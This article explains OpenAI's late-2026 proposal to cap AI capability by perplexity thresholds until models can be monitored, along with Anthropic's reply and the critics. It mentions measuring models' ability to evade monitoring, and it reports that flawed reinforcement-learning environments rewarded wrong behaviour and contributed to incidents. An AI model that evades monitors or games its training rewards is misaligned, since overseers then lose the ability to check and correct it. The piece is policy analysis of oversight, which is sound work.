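On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company would postpone pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, according to Landymore. Amodei wanted time to improve security and alignment, and said no particular incident had prompted the decision. Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help improve later ones.

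### How perplexity works

In September, Amodei had called for labs to slow AI development together, but *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (KIberblick, 2026) points out that there was no agreed way to measure its speed. On 22 November, *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) proposed one. Altman called the essay the most important thing OpenAI had published in a while.

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text that it did not see in training. A language model reads text as a series of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives a probability to each possible next token. If a test text has *n* tokens, and the model gave the correct ones the probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on up to *p*ₙ, then:

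perplexity = (1 / (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ))^(1/*n*)

Suppose the model gives every correct token a probability of 1/4. For a text of three tokens, the probabilities multiply to 1/64. The perplexity is the cube root of 64, which is 4, the same as for a random choice among four equally likely tokens each time. A perfect predictor would have a perplexity of 1.

Researchers usually report the natural logarithm of this number, which is called log-perplexity, cross-entropy loss or just loss. For a perplexity of 4, the loss is about 1.39. Lower is better for both measures.

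Pachocki chose this measure because predicting text and compressing it are equivalent. The higher the probability a model assigns to a token, the fewer bits a computer needs to store it. A token with a probability of 1/4, for instance, takes 2 bits. He argued that AI's intelligence comes mostly from training better compressors, and that the methods applied afterwards largely harness it.

OpenAI had tracked this score privately since at least 2019. Since GPT-3.5, it has tested its models on internal code that it keeps out of their training, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). The log-perplexities below come from Pachocki's essay, as reported in overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). The probabilities are geometric averages calculated from them, assuming natural logarithms.

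| Model or level | Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, the basis of the first ChatGPT | about 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 40% |
| Level at which models began solving open mathematical problems | about 0.76 | 47% |
| Level at which Pachocki expects further transformative abilities | about 0.68 to 0.70 | 50% to 51% |

The differences look small compared with the change in what the models can do, and no one can tell from them which ability will come next. Pachocki wrote that he did not know what would appear at 0.68 to 0.70, and that labs might not yet be testing for it.

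He wanted labs to agree on "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements", and to cross each one only once people could understand and monitor AI behavior well enough. His example of a sufficient milestone was a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring. He hoped the first limit would lead to a series of them. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, quotes the passage in full and adds that OpenAI staff quickly said they were not making a specific proposal.

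Davidmanheim also noticed that perplexity is hard to compare across labs, because Anthropic's models split text into more tokens than OpenAI's, and smaller pieces are easier to predict. If two models give the same passage a total probability of 1/256, one that splits it into four tokens has a perplexity of 4, while one that splits it into eight has a perplexity of 2, even though both predicted the passage equally well. Labs could correct for this by averaging over characters instead of tokens, but they would still need to test their models on the same text.

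Some people doubt OpenAI's own curve too. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026), Mowshowitz relays a concern that OpenAI had not corrected for a change, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, in how its models split text. The philosopher Toby Ord suspected that the curve's shape came from the way OpenAI measured it. Mowshowitz doubted this but noted that OpenAI had admitted its test set was small.

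### Altman and Brockman's post of 30 November

Eight days after Pachocki's essay, Altman and Brockman made limits OpenAI's position in *People must remain in control of the future*. They wrote that there should be limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, and that labs should have to show they have sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold. The limits could rise as safety methods improved and as people became more capable.

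Their main argument for limits is that even if AI is perfectly aligned, "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control" (quoted in Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*). In 2023, OpenAI mostly justified slowing down as a way to gain time to solve alignment or let society adapt. Time alone would not remove this newer danger, so some limits might have to last.

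They wrote that OpenAI would "rather never build superintelligence" than give up human control, and that every frontier lab should be willing to say the same. But they also thought it "imperative to continue building smarter AI" for the sake of science, business and national security.

They argued that shared rules were necessary because cautious labs would otherwise fall behind. But Altman had said at a recent Salesforce conference that no company should let its safety depend on what its rivals do (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI’s chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*), which is hard to reconcile with that argument. OpenAI's pauses are consistent with Altman's remark, while its proposal for permanent rules depends on agreement, as it did in 2023.

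Altman and Brockman favored perplexity as a measure, calling it their "closest approximation of model IQ", and wrote that the first threshold should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. They left it to society to decide how far superintelligence should exceed human intelligence. In May 2023 OpenAI had likewise wanted people around the world to decide the bounds for AI democratically, but said it did not know how to arrange this.

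### Limiting capability instead of compute

| | February 2023 | May 2023 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the limit covers | Growth of compute used for new models | Yearly growth of capability at the frontier | Level of capability, based on perplexity and other measures |
| Who agrees | The most advanced efforts | Leading developers, with the backing of a new international body | Frontier developers |
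| What triggers it | "At some point" | Not stated | A model reaching a threshold that nobody has set |
| What lets labs go further | The limit allows some growth every year | The limit allows some growth every year | Better understanding and monitoring of AI, shown before each threshold |
| Who enforces it | Not stated | An inspectorate like the International Atomic Energy Agency | Not stated |

OpenAI now supports limits more explicitly than it did in 2023, and it has given a condition for moving past them. It has also changed what it would limit. Under the November proposals, a lab that stayed above the agreed perplexity could build as many data centers as it wanted. The February 2023 suggestion did not restrict building either, but it would have restricted compute for research, which is expected to take nearly two-thirds of OpenAI's total in 2026. A lab that could not use new chips for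 research would have had much less reason to buy them. The November proposals would reduce a lab's reason to buy chips only if a limit stopped it from training the models it wants.

OpenAI first suggested limiting capability in May 2023, 20 months before Stargate, and there are good reasons for that choice. The change in its proposal therefore doesn't show that OpenAI was protecting its investments.

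The danger comes from what a model can do, which the compute used for one training run no longer predicts well. Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). Many took far fewer. A rule that applied only to runs above 10^26 would not have covered any of these models. A commenter from the research organization METR, whom Mowshowitz quotes, thought perplexity was a much better basis for pacing than compute alone, because much of the recent progress has come from using compute more efficiently.

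A better pretraining method lowers perplexity whether people or AI systems found it, and whether or not it needed more chips. A limit on perplexity would also let a lab avoid most arguments about which chips are used for customers and which for research.

However, a limit on perplexity is harder to check than one on compute, because outsiders can't measure the perplexity of a model they can't access. A limit on capability also lets chips and better algorithms accumulate while labs wait. Zach Stein-Perlman raised the objection about algorithms in a comment on Davidmanheim's post, fearing that if China then stole them, the slowdown would probably end suddenly. His first choice was to cap compute, and his second was to delay labs' use of new models.

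The chips matter at least as much to the 2023 argument. Suppose a lab reaches the limit and waits a year for better monitoring while its computing power quadruples. Once the monitoring is ready, the lab could start a training run four times as large as the one it gave up, with better algorithms. Under a limit on the growth of research compute, the lab would have expanded its research a little every year, with no such jump unless the agreement collapsed. Pachocki's successive limits could reduce the jump if they were close together, because the lab could then advance only one small step at a time.

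Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, therefore propose restricting the compute that companies use to improve AI capabilities, which is close to what OpenAI suggested in February 2023. They want a definition of capabilities research that companies can't escape by relabeling their work, and would rather include some harmless work than miss some that matters. The safest definition would cover everything an AI company does, but they would exempt narrow safety work and narrow product development unless the exemptions led to too many disputes.

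In May 2023 OpenAI wanted to limit AI capability and also track compute and energy use. That combination still looks stronger than either measure alone, because a capability limit is better for identifying models that should not exist yet, while a compute limit is better for slowing the work that leads up to them.

### Anthropic's reply

Mowshowitz had called on Anthropic to publish its own perplexity scores or explain why they were a poor measure. Anthropic did both on 4 December. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic and its chief science officer, published the loss curve of the company's models in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) and wrote that he was "eager to collaborate on shared measures for pacing". He called loss an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining, but saw three drawbacks in using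 it as a limit.

The first is that it leaves out reinforcement learning. Kaplan compared OpenAI's losses with the models' scores on an index of general capability that Anthropic uses internally. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) gives these figures:

| OpenAI model | Log-perplexity | Anthropic's capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
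| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 differ by 0.002 in loss and by 22 points on the index. A limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140. These comparisons rely on Anthropic's own index, but Mowshowitz had independently read OpenAI's curve similarly. He thought OpenAI's pretraining had hardly improved from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2, and that nearly all its progress had come from later stages of training.

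Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* estimated how much progress would continue under a perplexity limit, using reasoning models that anyone can download. Among models with equal perplexity, capability improved about 52% as fast as at the frontier of these downloadable models (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). A cap on perplexity would therefore slow progress by about half at most, and probably by less, since labs would put more effort into methods the cap didn't restrict. Ivanov was unsure whether the result applied to closed models like OpenAI's.

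Kaplan's second objection is that labs could make their models' scores worse without making the models weaker. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, suggest, for example, that a lab could surely build an extremely capable model that never used the letter "z". The model would score badly on ordinary text because perplexity heavily penalizes tokens to which a model gives almost no probability. Suppose 1 token in 100 contains a "z" and the model gives each of those a probability of one in a million. If its log-perplexity on the rest is 0.76, its overall log-perplexity rises to about 0.89, close to GPT-4's.

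Davidmanheim thought perplexity was still harder to manipulate than most alternatives, although he agreed that a lab could easily spoil its score on purpose. An inspector who could choose the test text and examine the model would probably notice the missing letter, but might miss a subtler trick.

Kaplan's third objection is that a cap on pretraining would push labs to do more reinforcement learning, which he thought might be more dangerous. Badly designed tasks can reward the wrong behavior. 凤凰网's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026) reports that Anthropic has thousands of training environments and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. If Kaplan is right, a limit on perplexity alone could make models less safe while progress continued.

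He proposed keeping loss as one measure and adding a model's overall capability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. He thought these measures could work together with Amodei's waiting period for new models. He also wanted outside evaluators to work inside the labs.

The disagreement is narrower than it sounds. Pachocki had also written "and other measurements", and acknowledged that perplexity is hard to compare across labs and does not reflect advances outside pretraining. Larsen and colleagues thought limiting perplexity would be good, but not as good as other ways of pacing AI, and that it could form part of a better system. Both companies seem to think labs should stop at agreed points until they can monitor their models better.

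Both OpenAI and Anthropic were still improving their own models. OpenAI's curve ends with an unreleased model from November, and Anthropic's ends with three unreleased models, from August, September and November. Anthropic's November model was a large advance over Claude Fable 5.2, the company's strongest released model, in both loss and overall capability.

### The missing numbers

Stephen Downes (2026), a Canadian writer on education and technology, wrote in *People must remain in control of the future* that Altman and Brockman's post was a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. He gave no detailed argument, but Constantin had already noted that Altman and Brockman did not propose a first limit, choose anyone to check that labs kept to it, or suggest what should happen to a lab that broke it. The Rupture Brief had also objected that each lab would score itself on its own private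 code.

The lack of an enforcer is surprising, because in September Pachocki asked for auditors, governments or international bodies to enforce safety standards. OpenAI has suggested that the discussion of perplexity could contribute to the White House Accord, in which labs promised to establish safety standards. The accord gives the companies somewhere to negotiate, but it does not settle who would enforce a limit.

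Stein-Perlman wrote that even if labs agreed to stop, nobody knows how to get strong evidence that it is safe to start again, and that nobody is likely to find out soon. Pachocki's suggested milestone, a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, is vague enough that a lab could declare success early. A useful agreement would have to specify in advance how well the new monitoring must work and who would test it. Davidmanheim would rather stop all training until there are agreed rules.

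Defenders can reasonably say that Pachocki wanted to start a discussion, and that he published data his competitors could use. But the longer OpenAI argues that limits are necessary now, the less it can rely on the conditional wording of 2023. Critics would have a stronger case that OpenAI is inconsistent if it kept tripling its research compute while negotiations made no progress, and a weaker one if it accepted a specific limit and an outside check on itself, even if these took effect only when its rivals signed.

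In an interview that MIT Technology Review published on 7 December, Pachocki said, "We must establish a stopping point". He has already given some idea of where it could be. OpenAI's newest models score below 0.8, and he expects the next transformative abilities at about 0.68 to 0.70. He also thinks another burst of pretraining advances could come as soon as 2027, which would leave labs very little time to agree on a limit before they reach that level.
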